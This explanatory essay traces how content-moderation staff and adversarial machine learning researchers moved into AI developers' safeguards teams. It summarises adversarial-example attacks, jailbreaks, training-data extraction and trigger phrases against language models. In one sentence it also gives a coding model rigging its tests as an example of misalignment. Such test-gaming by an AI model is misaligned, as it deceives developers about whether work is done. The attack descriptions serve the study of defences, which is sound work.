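# How content moderation and adversarial machine learning staff came to work in AI developers' safeguards teams

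## What did the two professions do before they met in AI companies?

Trust and safety is the profession that writes, applies and enforces an online service's rules against abuse. Its members remove listings for stolen goods from auction sites and death threats from social networks. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and of how to defend against this. A typical question is which words a spammer must add to an email to get it past a filter. Until about 2022 the two professions had separate journals and conferences, even where one company, such as Google, employed people from both. Then frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, for example), began to hire from both to work on the same problem, customers who use models to do harm.

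### Trust and safety

Owners of early websites and chat rooms deleted insults and blocked spammers themselves, case by case. Almost no technology company had a team for this work before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), which was founded in 2020. TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* describes eBay as an early adopter of the phrase "trust and safety", with "trust" meaning trust among the site's users and in the company, and "safety" meaning keeping those users safe.

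Social media gradually made the job much bigger. For *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, Jackson (2025) interviewed Danielle Citron, a law professor who had advised several of the companies. She recalled that in 2009 Twitter had one employee, Del Harvey, and one helper to deal with spam and abuse. Twitter's public rules were about a sentence long, and Facebook kept its working definition of hate speech in an internal manual, which leaked in 2011. According to Citron, the funding came in 2014, when harassment of women in the games industry and the theft of celebrities' nude photographs reached the national press, and advertisers objected to seeing their brands beside rape threats.

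This work expanded further after the 2016 US election. Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook from 2016 to 2019, told Jackson that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, had reached more than 100 million Americans through Facebook's Pages. In response, he said, every product team set up its own "integrity" team. The biggest social media companies already had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing such work by the mid-2010s, according to Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026).

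By 2021 large platforms handled abuse in a fairly settled sequence. A policy team wrote the rules. Classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories (here usually harmful or harmless), scanned posts, and users reported what the classifiers missed. Human reviewers, many of them contractors, compared the doubtful cases with the rules. The platform then moved to enforcement, meaning action against a rule-breaking request or account, which could be a warning label, a deleted post, a ban or, in grave cases, a referral to the police. Many services let users appeal, and in 2020 Facebook set up an independent Oversight Board to rule on contested decisions. According to an article in Lawfare, Twitter's staff treated their past rulings much as a court treats precedent and agonised over whether new decisions fitted them.

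Alongside this casework, investigators did threat intelligence, which means finding out who is abusing a service, how and why. They might discover, for example, that dozens of Pages with American-sounding names all belong to one office in St Petersburg.

To define the measures that such teams use, suppose that people put up 100,000 posts on a site in a day and that 300 of them are threats. Prevalence, the share of all content or users that falls under a harm category, is 0.3%. A classifier flags 100 posts, of which 90 are threats. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 90%. Its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 30%. The other 10 flagged posts are among the 99,700 harmless ones, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, is about 0.01%.

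This work requires no licence, and people come to it from varied backgrounds. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 practitioners between June 2023 and July 2024 for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. Of the 27 who mentioned what they had studied, eight named political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science and four law. More than a third had at some point worked in moderation or customer service. The sample leans towards managers and North America, so the proportions are rough, but Citron and Waldman list much the same backgrounds and add law enforcement. Shulruff and Menking doubt that the field yet counts as a profession in the strict sense, since it requires no formal education or training. By 2021, however, it had TSPA, the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, launched that year, and the conference series Content Moderation at Scale, where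 practitioners began publicly sharing data about their work in 2018.

TSPA says companies paid for this work partly because they feared that abuse would erode users' experience, the company's reputation and its profits. It adds that many teams began as a way to comply with the law, which is why some remain close to the legal department. Citron attributes the spending to advertisers. Guarna's *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”* (2026) studies eBay from 1995 to 2007 and traces its system of control to the corporate pressures on a start-up that was becoming a public company. Allen gives the staff more credit. He said a few employees had usually been raising the problem for a year but got a hearing only when bad press arrived. If he is right, outside pressure decided when a company acted, and existing staff had considerable influence over what it then did.

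### Adversarial machine learning

Trust and safety teams worked on spam early on, and adversarial machine learning also began with spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could trick a simple filter while leaving the message readable. Meanwhile, spammers were misspelling words typical of spam and adding innocent ones to get past filters. In 2005 they moved their text into images. Engineers built filters that read text in images, and spammers then covered the images with noise.

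The subject drew much wider attention after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied the neural networks that had recently become very good at recognising images. They took a picture that a network labelled correctly and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change to its pixels that would produce a different label of their choosing. They found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and a person could hardly see the changes. After such changes, a network labelled every photograph in one ordinary set "ostrich". The team named such inputs adversarial examples.

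Random noise harms a network's accuracy much less than an adversarial change does. In one experiment, a network still recognized about half of the handwritten digits under noise so heavy that a person could barely read them, but it recognized none of the digits with a far smaller adversarial change. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks trained on different data, so an attacker might not need access to the target network.

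A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples work because networks behave in a nearly linear way. A linear unit multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum moves by ε·m·n, where *m* is the average size of a weight. An image has so many pixels that the sum can move a long way even when ε is too small to notice. They used this to make adversarial examples in a single step, by taking the gradient of the network's error *J* with respect to the image *x* (the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the error) and adding η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ) to the image.

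This step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images in a standard set of handwritten digits, though people could still read them. The researchers then mixed such images, with their correct labels, into the training data. This procedure, called adversarial training, cut the failure rate against the same attack to 17.9%. On the images it still got wrong, the network's average confidence was 81.4%.

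Over the following years researchers published many defences, and other researchers quickly broke most of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven depended, by design or by accident, on leaving the attacker without a usable gradient, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no slope. The three researchers estimated the missing gradient by other means and defeated six of the seven completely and the last in part. They pointed out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no method does. The nine also included a version of adversarial training from Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which held up. It kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs under attack,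 while several of the other defences fell to zero.

The usual score in these contests is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden result. If 60 of 100 altered photographs get the wrong label, the rate is 60%. This number means little unless the tester states what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore asked everyone who proposes a defence to begin with a threat model, an explicit statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In a typical threat model, the attacker wants the network to give any wrong label, knows everything about the network, and may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

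They also insisted on adaptive evaluation, which means testing a defence against attackers who know how it works and adjust to it. If a defence blurs each picture before classifying it, the tester must look for changes that survive blurring. They were this strict because ordinary testing hardly ever finds rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for one.

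Researchers took the advice to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but the defences still failed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of new defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from three major conferences and broke all of them using only well-known tools. A common fault was reusing an adaptive attack that an earlier paper had fitted to a different defence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still described robustness to tiny pixel changes as a "toy" problem that remained largely unsolved. Apart from adversarial training, the field had by 2021 made more progress in testing defences than in building ones that worked.

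Some funders valued this research for its bearing on AI safety, which had little to do with spam. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker with a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, recommended $1,430,000 over three years to MIT for Mądry's work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It used the same phrase in recommending $330,000 to Carnegie Mellon University for Zico Kolter's research and $330,792 to Stanford for Dimitris Tsipras's. The grant notices are a few lines long and don't explain how the research would improve safety. Carlini and colleagues offer a possible justification. They argue that if a capable opponent who is trying hard can't make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that the system won't misbehave by chance.

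The argument matters because people worry about two kinds of harm from AI. Misuse is harm caused by a person using the model badly, as when a fraudster has it write phishing emails. Misalignment is harm caused by the model pursuing something its developer did not intend, as when a coding model rigs the tests on its program instead of fixing the program. Resistance to attack is directly relevant to misuse. It is relevant to misalignment only because attacking a model can expose worst-case behaviour that ordinary testing would never trigger.

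Pixel changes may have been a poor test case. Carlini and colleagues conceded that the standard threat model matched real threats poorly, but argued that a system that failed this easy version would almost certainly fail a realistic one. In *Robust ML*, a set of slides from 2023 or later, Mądry granted that the field had made a lot of progress on its formal problem but doubted that anyone could write down explicitly what a model should withstand. He preferred monitoring and auditing to certification, an approach closer to what trust and safety teams had already been doing.

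### The two side by side

| | Trust and safety | Adversarial machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical training | Political science, psychology, law or computer science, often with a start in moderation or customer service | Research in machine learning or computer security, at a university or a company laboratory |
| Typical opponent | Spammers, fraudsters, harassers and propagandists, with real motives and uneven skill | An imagined attacker who knows the whole system; in practice, another researcher |
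| Unit of work | A post, a listing or an account | A model or a defence |
| Good result | Less abuse reaches users, decisions are consistent, and few harmless posts come down | No attack within the threat model succeeds, or a new attack refutes a published claim |

Trust and safety practitioners disagree less about their tasks than about whom they serve. The people Shulruff and Menking interviewed talked about protecting users, but an earlier study by Denyer Willis, based on 64 interviews, concluded that trust and safety staff mainly protect their companies. In adversarial machine learning, the weak point is the assumed attacker. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial reason to trick a self-driving car into misreading a road sign, one of the field's standard examples.

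### What the AI developers had in early 2022

In early 2022 neither profession had an obvious place in an AI company. OpenAI had a small staff and sold access to its GPT-3 language model through a programming interface, which let other firms' software send text to the model and get text back. Its published usage policy listed what customers could not do with the model, such as send spam. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had no product for sale. Google and Meta had large moderation departments, but these worked on services such as YouTube and Facebook, and the companies' biggest language models were still research projects. No developer had a chatbot with a mass audience until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

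The terms for the work that followed come from both fields. Safeguards are measures that stop or limit harmful use of a deployed model. They consist of refusals that the developer trains into the model, classifiers (such as one that blocks answers about making nerve gas), monitoring and account enforcement. A safeguards team is any developer group responsible for these measures, whatever its official name. OpenAI has used "safety systems" and Anthropic has used "safeguards". Red-teaming means authorised attempts to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a developer might pay chemists to try to get weapons advice out of a model before release. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, such as a request presented as a scene in a novel. It is universal if it works across most forbidden requests, as with a paragraph that a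 user can paste in front of any of them.

An attack with an adversarial photograph has worked if the model labels it incorrectly. Jailbreaks have no such test because, as Rando and colleagues point out, "harmful" content has no formal definition. Somebody has to decide what counts as harmful and write it down clearly enough for others to apply, which trust and safety staff had been doing for years.

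## Which trust-and-safety staff moved to AI developers, and why?

Dave Willner worked on content policy for most of his career before becoming OpenAI's first head of trust and safety. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*, a short biography, he started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords. He then joined the company's original team of moderators, wrote its first systematic content policies and built the team that maintains them. He left in 2013, advised several start-ups, and went to Airbnb in 2015 to build its Community Policy team. After leaving Airbnb in 2021, he worked for OpenAI as a consultant before taking the trust and safety job.

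OpenAI's head of trust and safety started the job in February 2022, according to two news reports from July 2023, NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* and *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down*. That was nine months before ChatGPT launched, when OpenAI was selling GPT-3 mostly to other firms. The big layoffs at social media companies didn't begin until that autumn, so neither they nor ChatGPT's mass audience can explain the first move. OpenAI seems to have wanted somebody who could write and apply rules while its product was still fairly obscure.

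Willner left in July 2023, citing the job's growing demands on his family life. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over his team temporarily, and OpenAI said it wanted a "technically-skilled lead" to replace him. The company may have come to see the work as partly engineering, though one phrase in a press statement is weak evidence of that.

### Anthropic's recruits

Anthropic was still assembling its team two years after OpenAI hired Willner. In a job advertisement of 9 January 2024, *Trust and Safety Enforcement Lead*, the company sought someone to build up the group that enforced its usage policy and to supervise large-scale review of doubtful cases. In another, *Policy Design Manager, Child Safety and Emotional and Psychological Harm*, online by May 2024, it told applicants that they would be "an early member of the team".

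Five people who took senior posts at AI developers have public biographies, though most omit the date they joined. Together, the five had done every part of trust-and-safety work as platforms had divided it by 2021, from writing rules to investigating offenders.

Alex Sanderford and Ryn Linthicum both wrote policy at TikTok before joining Anthropic. Sanderford spent a decade in national security before she set up TikTok's policies on integrity and authenticity. At Anthropic she became head of trust and safety policy and enforcement and also led a working group on elections, according to Aspen Digital's *Alex Sanderford*. Linthicum, who has a master's degree in clinical psychology, led TikTok's global policy team for mental health. The team Linthicum leads at Anthropic covers child safety, mental health, human trafficking and adult content, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum*.

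Vinay Rao worked in engineering, modelling semiconductors and doing oil-field research, before he moved into abuse prevention, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao*. He then led teams that built safety systems at Google, the payments company Stripe and Airbnb, dealing with problems such as spam websites and bad advertisements. After running analytics and detection at YouTube, he became Anthropic's head of safeguards, responsible for detecting misuse and acting on it.

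Colleen Mearn runs the enforcement side. She began as an FBI intelligence analyst specialising in the financing of al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. According to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn*, she then led policy and enforcement at YouTube for dangerous content, medical misinformation and the rules on which videos may earn money. She next built the policies and moderation procedures at Clubhouse, an audio chat app.

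The fifth is Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. According to his contributor's page at SANS, a security training organisation, he worked on threat intelligence at Google during the 2020 US election and the COVID-19 pandemic, and shaped the company's approach to violent extremism. He then built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*, his team at Anthropic looks for new ways to evade the company's own safeguards, so it does some red-teaming as well as investigation.

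The five were managers, investigators and engineers, and two had worked on national security before they worked in technology. Unlike Willner, none of them seems to have started as a content moderator.

### OpenAI's investigators and policy staff

Ben Nimmo, an investigator, was OpenAI's most prominent recruit from a platform after Willner. He calls himself a medievalist by training and "not a techie by any stretch of the imagination". He was a journalist and a NATO press officer, then co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and became the first head of investigations at Graphika, a social media research firm, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Ben Nimmo*. In 2016 he was one of the first researchers to identify Russian interference in American politics online. Facebook hired him in February 2021 to lead its global threat investigations, and OpenAI hired him in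 February 2024.

Zakrzewski profiled Nimmo for the Washington Post in autumn 2024, in *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*. She reported that many observers saw his appointment as an attempt by OpenAI to avoid the mistakes social media companies had made in earlier elections. Only a handful of people at OpenAI worked full-time on threat investigations, she found, while Meta, which Nimmo had left, had a far larger team.

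OpenAI has since spread this work over several departments. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, an undated job advertisement, places the threat intelligence team under Security and assigns it to catch people who try to break into the company's systems or misuse its models. Trust and safety is a separate department. Its User Safety and Risk Operations group handles abuse, fraud and other risks to users, according to OpenAI's *Device Safety & Risk Operations Specialist, User Safety & Risk Operations*.

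OpenAI's Product Policy team is another separate team, and it has repeatedly hired former Meta staff. Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president until January 2026, had worked at Meta and at the data company Palantir, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Fires Ryan Beiermeister, Vice President of Product Policy, Amid Internal Dispute*. People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer* describes two more specialists who had joined the team by July 2026. John Buckley, who leads child safety policy, investigated child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent at Facebook and Instagram, and later worked on child safety at YouTube, Google and LEGO. Brian Fishman was senior director for counterterrorism and dangerous organisations at Facebook and then co-founded Cinder, which makes software for trust and safety teams. OpenAI hired him to prevent the use of AI for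 violence and political manipulation.

Some people moved from platforms to AI developers for jobs outside trust and safety. Chloé Bakalar spent six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist, and became OpenAI's AI ethics lead in August 2025. She held that job for less than a year and had no rules to enforce against customers. Her work concerned ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

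### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta could fill safeguards posts from its own moderation departments. Cristian Canton Ferrer led the computer vision team in its Community Integrity division, which dealt with harmful content and manipulated media, before he became head of Responsible AI, according to UPF's *Canton Ferrer, Cristian*.

Meta also hired from outside. Ella Irwin joined Twitter in June 2022 and took over trust and safety that November, when Yoel Roth resigned. She resigned in June 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *Twitter’s head of trust and safety says she has resigned* (2023). She next joined Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generator, as its first senior vice president of integrity, according to the company's *Introducing Our New SVP of Integrity, Ella Irwin*. She then became Meta's product leader for the safety of generative AI (systems that produce text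 or images), according to Credo AI's *Ella Irwin*. Her career is the closest of these to the popular picture of people leaving a shrinking moderation team for an AI company, although she resigned from Twitter and did not go straight to a frontier developer.

Elon Musk's X, formerly Twitter, filled her old post in April 2024 with Kylie McRoberts, who already worked there (Associated Press, 2024). That job was at the social network, not at xAI, Musk's AI developer. Transfers within a group of companies are generally harder for outsiders to see than a resignation followed by a new employer's announcement. Google, for example, owns both YouTube and Google DeepMind, and could staff a safeguards team without anyone appearing to change jobs.

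### Why people left the platforms

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and laid off thousands of employees that autumn. Roth told Poynter (2023) the following June that a "vanishingly small number" of the 200 people who had worked under him were still there. One member of his core team of policy staff and investigators remained.

Other companies followed with layoffs. By February 2023, social media companies had cut hundreds of content moderation jobs, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink ‘trust and safety’ teams* (2023). That spring, CNN reported that Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, had laid off people who worked on trust and safety and on responsible AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta would return to "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles".

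People who knew the industry disagreed about the cause. Katie Paul, director of the research group Tech Transparency Project, told CNN that Twitter had given the others cover by going first. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, suspected that executives were tired of paying for teams that brought them only criticism and had begun to ask whether the investment was worth it. Both may be right, since companies that already doubted the work's value would have welcomed a precedent.

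The political climate then worsened. *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), from the newsletter Platformer, described continuing layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft, a retreat from rules against hate speech and propaganda, and US House hearings in which Jim Jordan, a Republican, attacked companies for discussing content removals with the previous administration. By December 2025 the State Department was moving towards denying visas to people involved in content moderation, according to a Washington Post story summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

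Platformer also blamed the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires large platforms to assess their risks and submit to audits. The law was supposed to strengthen the profession, but Platformer argued that it hastened the change from an idealistic project to "a dull compliance regime", in which lawyers decide what matters. Staff at the profession's 2025 conference, however, told Platformer that their jobs were mostly the same as before, and that new laws had finally forced their employers to pay attention to child safety.

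Anyone who joined an AI developer to escape compliance work may have encountered it there too. According to a job-board copy of the notice, Anthropic has advertised for a Content Moderation Specialist in its Integrity and Compliance function, whose regulatory work includes sanctions, export controls and AI safety laws.

The layoffs probably enlarged the pool of experienced applicants, but they don't explain the best-documented moves well. Willner left Airbnb a year before the cuts began. Nimmo had a senior post at Meta, which had many more investigators than OpenAI. Before Anthropic, Mearn and Klein last worked at Clubhouse and Coinbase, which were not the companies in the headlines. The biographies don't give reasons for leaving, and people rarely mention losing a job in one. A laid-off analyst who joined Anthropic in 2024 would not appear in this record.

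Jobs in AI weren't always secure either. In 2023 Microsoft cut a team that helped product staff apply the company's responsible AI principles, although it told CNN that hundreds of other employees still worked on such issues. Jevin West, a professor at the University of Washington, thought that companies racing to build AI probably didn't want these teams slowing them down.

### What the AI developers offered

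Few of the people who moved have explained their decision publicly, so most of the evidence about what attracted them comes from employers. Buckley is an exception. When he announced his move to OpenAI, he called AI one of the most important areas for child protection, because young people and those who exploit them both tend to adopt new technology early. He also said that OpenAI's existing measures, such as parental controls for teenagers' accounts, had influenced him. A new employee can be expected to praise the employer, but his first reason would apply to any company whose chatbot millions of teenagers use.

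Nimmo liked the tools. He told Zakrzewski that AI let him do investigative analysis on a much larger scale, even though he was not a technician. At OpenAI he could also see how propagandists prepared their material, whereas at Meta he had mostly seen what they posted.

Another attraction was that AI developers were still working out their rules, so people who enjoyed building policy from an early stage could do it again there. By 2022 a policy manager at a large platform was usually amending a long manual that other people had written. Anthropic told applicants for its child safety post that they would help shape how it made policy, and OpenAI described its risk operations team as one that works in "new, ambiguous, and fast-moving areas" and defines what needs to be built. Willner and Mearn had built policy teams or procedures from very little at earlier employers, as Klein had at Coinbase.

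Whether pay drew staff to AI developers is harder to judge. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's openings for safeguards specialists in 2026 paid in the middle to upper $200,000s. A fair comparison would need the pay of equivalent staff at Meta or YouTube, and figures from 2026 don't show what Anthropic paid in 2023 or 2024.

The developers wanted people with experience in this work. *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse*, a later job advertisement, requires at least three years in trust and safety, content moderation, counter-exploitation or a similar field. Some executives had also seen the platforms' failures firsthand. Fidji Simo, a former head of Facebook, became OpenAI's chief executive of applications in 2025. Paoli (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products* that Simo thought Meta had anticipated risks badly,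 and that her first task at OpenAI was to address concerns about mental health.

### Specialists in extremism, chemical weapons and explosives

The first recruits from platforms were mostly generalists, or specialists in harms that platforms already knew, such as election propaganda. Developers later looked for people who knew one danger in depth. Hiring extremism experts was a fairly small change, since Facebook and Google had employed them for years, including Fishman and Klein. Anthropic advertised for a *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms* to manage several policy teams, including one for radicalisation and one for child safety.

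Weapons were a bigger change, because social media companies had rarely needed a chemist to decide whether a post broke the rules. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions about a synthesis, so its developer needs someone who knows which answers would really help a poisoner. Konrad (2026) wrote about an Anthropic advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, published on 21 January 2026. Applicants needed a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a similar field, and expertise in explosives, chemical weapons or both.

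The vacancy became general news in March. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) gave the salary as US$245,000 to US$285,000 and reported that OpenAI was also looking for chemical weapons experts. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) described the post as filled, but the headline was at least premature. Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), a copy of the same advertisement, is dated 28 April. Anthropic may have struggled to find a candidate, or it may have wanted more than one.

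By July, Axios had counted 32 openings at Anthropic for roles meant to prevent dangerous uses of AI. They covered chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime, and one was for an enforcement analyst on radiological and nuclear harms. Anthropic told Axios that it used such specific titles to attract the right candidates. It also wanted analysts who could think like someone trying to evade detection, a skill that fraud investigators and adversarial researchers share. At the same time, OpenAI was hiring a researcher on biological and chemical risks at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000.

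Many of these newcomers would never have called themselves trust and safety staff, but their jobs follow the profession's pattern. Policy managers write the rules, and enforcement analysts apply them to flagged accounts. A chemist who takes one of these jobs joins the profession by doing its work, as a former FBI analyst did at YouTube.

AI companies were also hiring former intelligence officers to protect the companies themselves. In November 2026 The Straits Times' *Help wanted* described a growing demand for counter-intelligence experts to guard against spies, blackmail and the theft of trade secrets, with most salaries between US$200,000 and US$500,000. Safeguards teams, by contrast, protect other people from what customers do with the model, though OpenAI's threat intelligence team does both jobs.

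### How many people moved?

In 2025, The Information, a technology news site, analysed LinkedIn profiles and found that about 630 people who listed OpenAI as their current employer had previously worked for Meta. That was about 20% of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees. Former Meta staff had their own channel on OpenAI's internal chat system.

The figure covers former Meta employees in every kind of job, so it would include an engineer from Facebook's advertising system but not a moderator from YouTube or TikTok who had never worked for Meta. The Information connected the arrivals with OpenAI's interest in Meta's ways of gaining users and revenue, so many of the 630 probably worked on products and growth. The percentage is approximate because it divides a count of LinkedIn profiles by an estimate of total staff, and some employees have no profile or an outdated one.

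Figures for safety staff are vaguer. Anthropic told Axios in July 2026 that it employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety, which could include both misalignment researchers and analysts who ban fraudsters. A few months earlier, Olson (2026) had roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The two claims may be compatible, depending on who counts as safety staff.

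Even so, the figures set a loose upper limit on the share of the profession that moved to Anthropic. The profession already had thousands of people, counting contractors, by the mid-2010s, and Stanford CIS, a law school centre, says the profession's association has more than 2,000 members. If all of Anthropic's hundreds of safeguards staff had come from platforms, which is certainly not the case, they would still be a small fraction of the profession. A good part of Anthropic's safeguards leadership came from the platforms, but most of the platforms' trust-and-safety workforce stayed where it was or ended up out of work.

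There seems to be no public count of how many safeguards staff at any frontier developer came from trust and safety, or of how many people who lost platform jobs after 2022 joined AI companies. Contract moderators, who did most of the reviewing on platforms, barely appear in the record. A good count would also have to exclude people who have since left, such as Willner, who went on to co-found Zentropi, which makes a small language model for classifying content, and Rao, who is now chief technology officer of ROOST, which builds open-source tools for safety teams.

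## Which adversarial machine learning researchers moved, and into which teams?

Adversarial machine learning researchers are easier to trace than moderators because they publish under their own names and often keep a personal web page. Some who joined frontier developers built safeguards. Others moved to related subjects, such as assessing catastrophic risk, or to making models more capable. A few kept their university jobs and advised a developer, sat on its board or sold tests.

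### Researchers already at the developers

Some adversarial machine learning researchers had worked at large technology companies from the start. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy were at Google when they published their explanation of adversarial examples in 2014. Nicholas Carlini, who went on to break many defences against such examples, joined Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, in 2018 after finishing his doctorate.

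Two of his colleagues there, Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson, announced a contest that year for a classifier that could tell birds from bicycles no matter how an attacker changed the pictures. Brown then helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Olsson went to Open Philanthropy, where she and her colleague Daniel Dewey assessed the grant for Aleksander Mądry's research at MIT. They also assessed a $330,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended to the University of California, Berkeley, for the work of David Wagner, Carlini's doctoral supervisor. Olsson had also joined Anthropic by the end of 2021.

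Academics and company researchers also wrote papers together. A 2021 paper showed how to make a language model output passages of its training data word for word. Eric Wallace, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote it with Carlini, Brown, Dawn Song and others, according to his publication list. Song was one of his two supervisors.

So when ChatGPT appeared, the developers already employed people who knew the subject and its leading academics.

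### Mądry and OpenAI's Preparedness team

Mądry was the most senior academic to take a staff job. In 2023 he became the first head of Preparedness, a new OpenAI team that assessed catastrophic risk. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum on AI that December, he listed the team's four initial subjects: personalised persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and "model autonomy", roughly a model's ability to act without human help. The team would also look for "unknown unknowns", risks nobody had yet thought to track.

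Three days later, in *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a meeting of safety researchers how the team fitted into the company. He said that the Safety Systems team worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, and the Superalignment team worried about AI itself doing bad things to people. Preparedness would study how the harm bad people could do with AI changed over time, and how to contain it.

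This was a change of subject from robustness research, which studies whether an attacker can get past a model's defences. Preparedness mainly studied how much a model could help an attacker who got past them, and what it might do by itself. Mądry didn't mention adversarial examples in either text, although some habits from robustness research seem to have carried over. He said that anyone who declared a risk not yet real had better be very confident in their reasons, and he called paranoia a guiding principle. That caution made sense coming from a field where so many published defences had failed. OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning in July 2024, so he ran the team for less than a year.

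Two of his doctoral students also went to OpenAI, where they did different kinds of work. Hadi Salman worked on robustness at Microsoft Research for two years, then studied robust and reliable systems for his doctorate at MIT. He now describes himself as a research lead working on "advancing the frontier of large language models", which means making them more capable.

Saachi Jain leads the safety training team, which trains models to be safe and reliable before OpenAI ships them. Robustness was a small part of Jain's doctorate, which mostly concerned how models represent data and what biases result. Jain's publication list does include a 2022 paper on certified robustness, which here means proving that no change confined to a small patch of an image can alter its label. The other student had a stronger background in robustness but left the subject. Mądry may have helped to recruit both,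 but neither student's homepage describes how they were hired.

### OpenAI's robustness researchers

Wallace moved most directly from attacking models to defending them. In 2019 he and several colleagues found short phrases that, when added to any text, made a language model produce a chosen output. He also worked on extracting a model's training data and on stealing parts of the model itself. *Eric Wallace*, his entry in The Org's directory of company staff, lists November 2023 as his start date at OpenAI. Such directories are often unreliable, but the date fits his own record of teaching at Berkeley that summer.

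In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed training a model to prioritize the developer's instructions over conflicting text from users or third parties, such as a web page the model reads. Two co-authors, Lilian Weng and Johannes Heidecke, already worked at OpenAI, and each led its safety systems work at some point.

Wallace's job has since widened. He co-leads a team called Alignment Training, which covers safety, alignment and capabilities. His listed subjects include jailbreak defences, refusal training and tests of whether models could assist with biological harm. He has also contributed to OpenAI's reasoning models and GPT-5. He builds safeguards, assesses risk and improves products, so his job is hard to classify as any one of these.

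Others with similar backgrounds joined Wallace. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes training data for teaching models the same ranking of instructions. Its 13 authors were all at OpenAI, and three of them (Christopher Choquette-Choo, Milad Nasr and Nikhil Kandpal) had published attacks on language models with Wallace by 2023. Choquette-Choo had previously done privacy and security research at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, where he led the privacy and security evaluations of frontier models, according to a profile by MATS, a research training programme (*Christopher Choquette Choo*). OpenAI probably recruited partly through acquaintance, as research groups usually do, but the author lists show only that these people knew one another.

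OpenAI also filled such jobs from outside the field. Sam Toyer, another of the 13, studied under Stuart Russell at Berkeley from 2018 to 2024 and was interested in agents that can work out what their owners want, according to *Sam Toyer*, a page from Russell's research centre, CHAI. Kaiwen Wang, who works on robustness and safeguards at OpenAI, took his doctorate in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by trial and reward. Before that, MATS reports, he spent two years at Facebook, where he was building its reinforcement learning platform and did not work on moderation.

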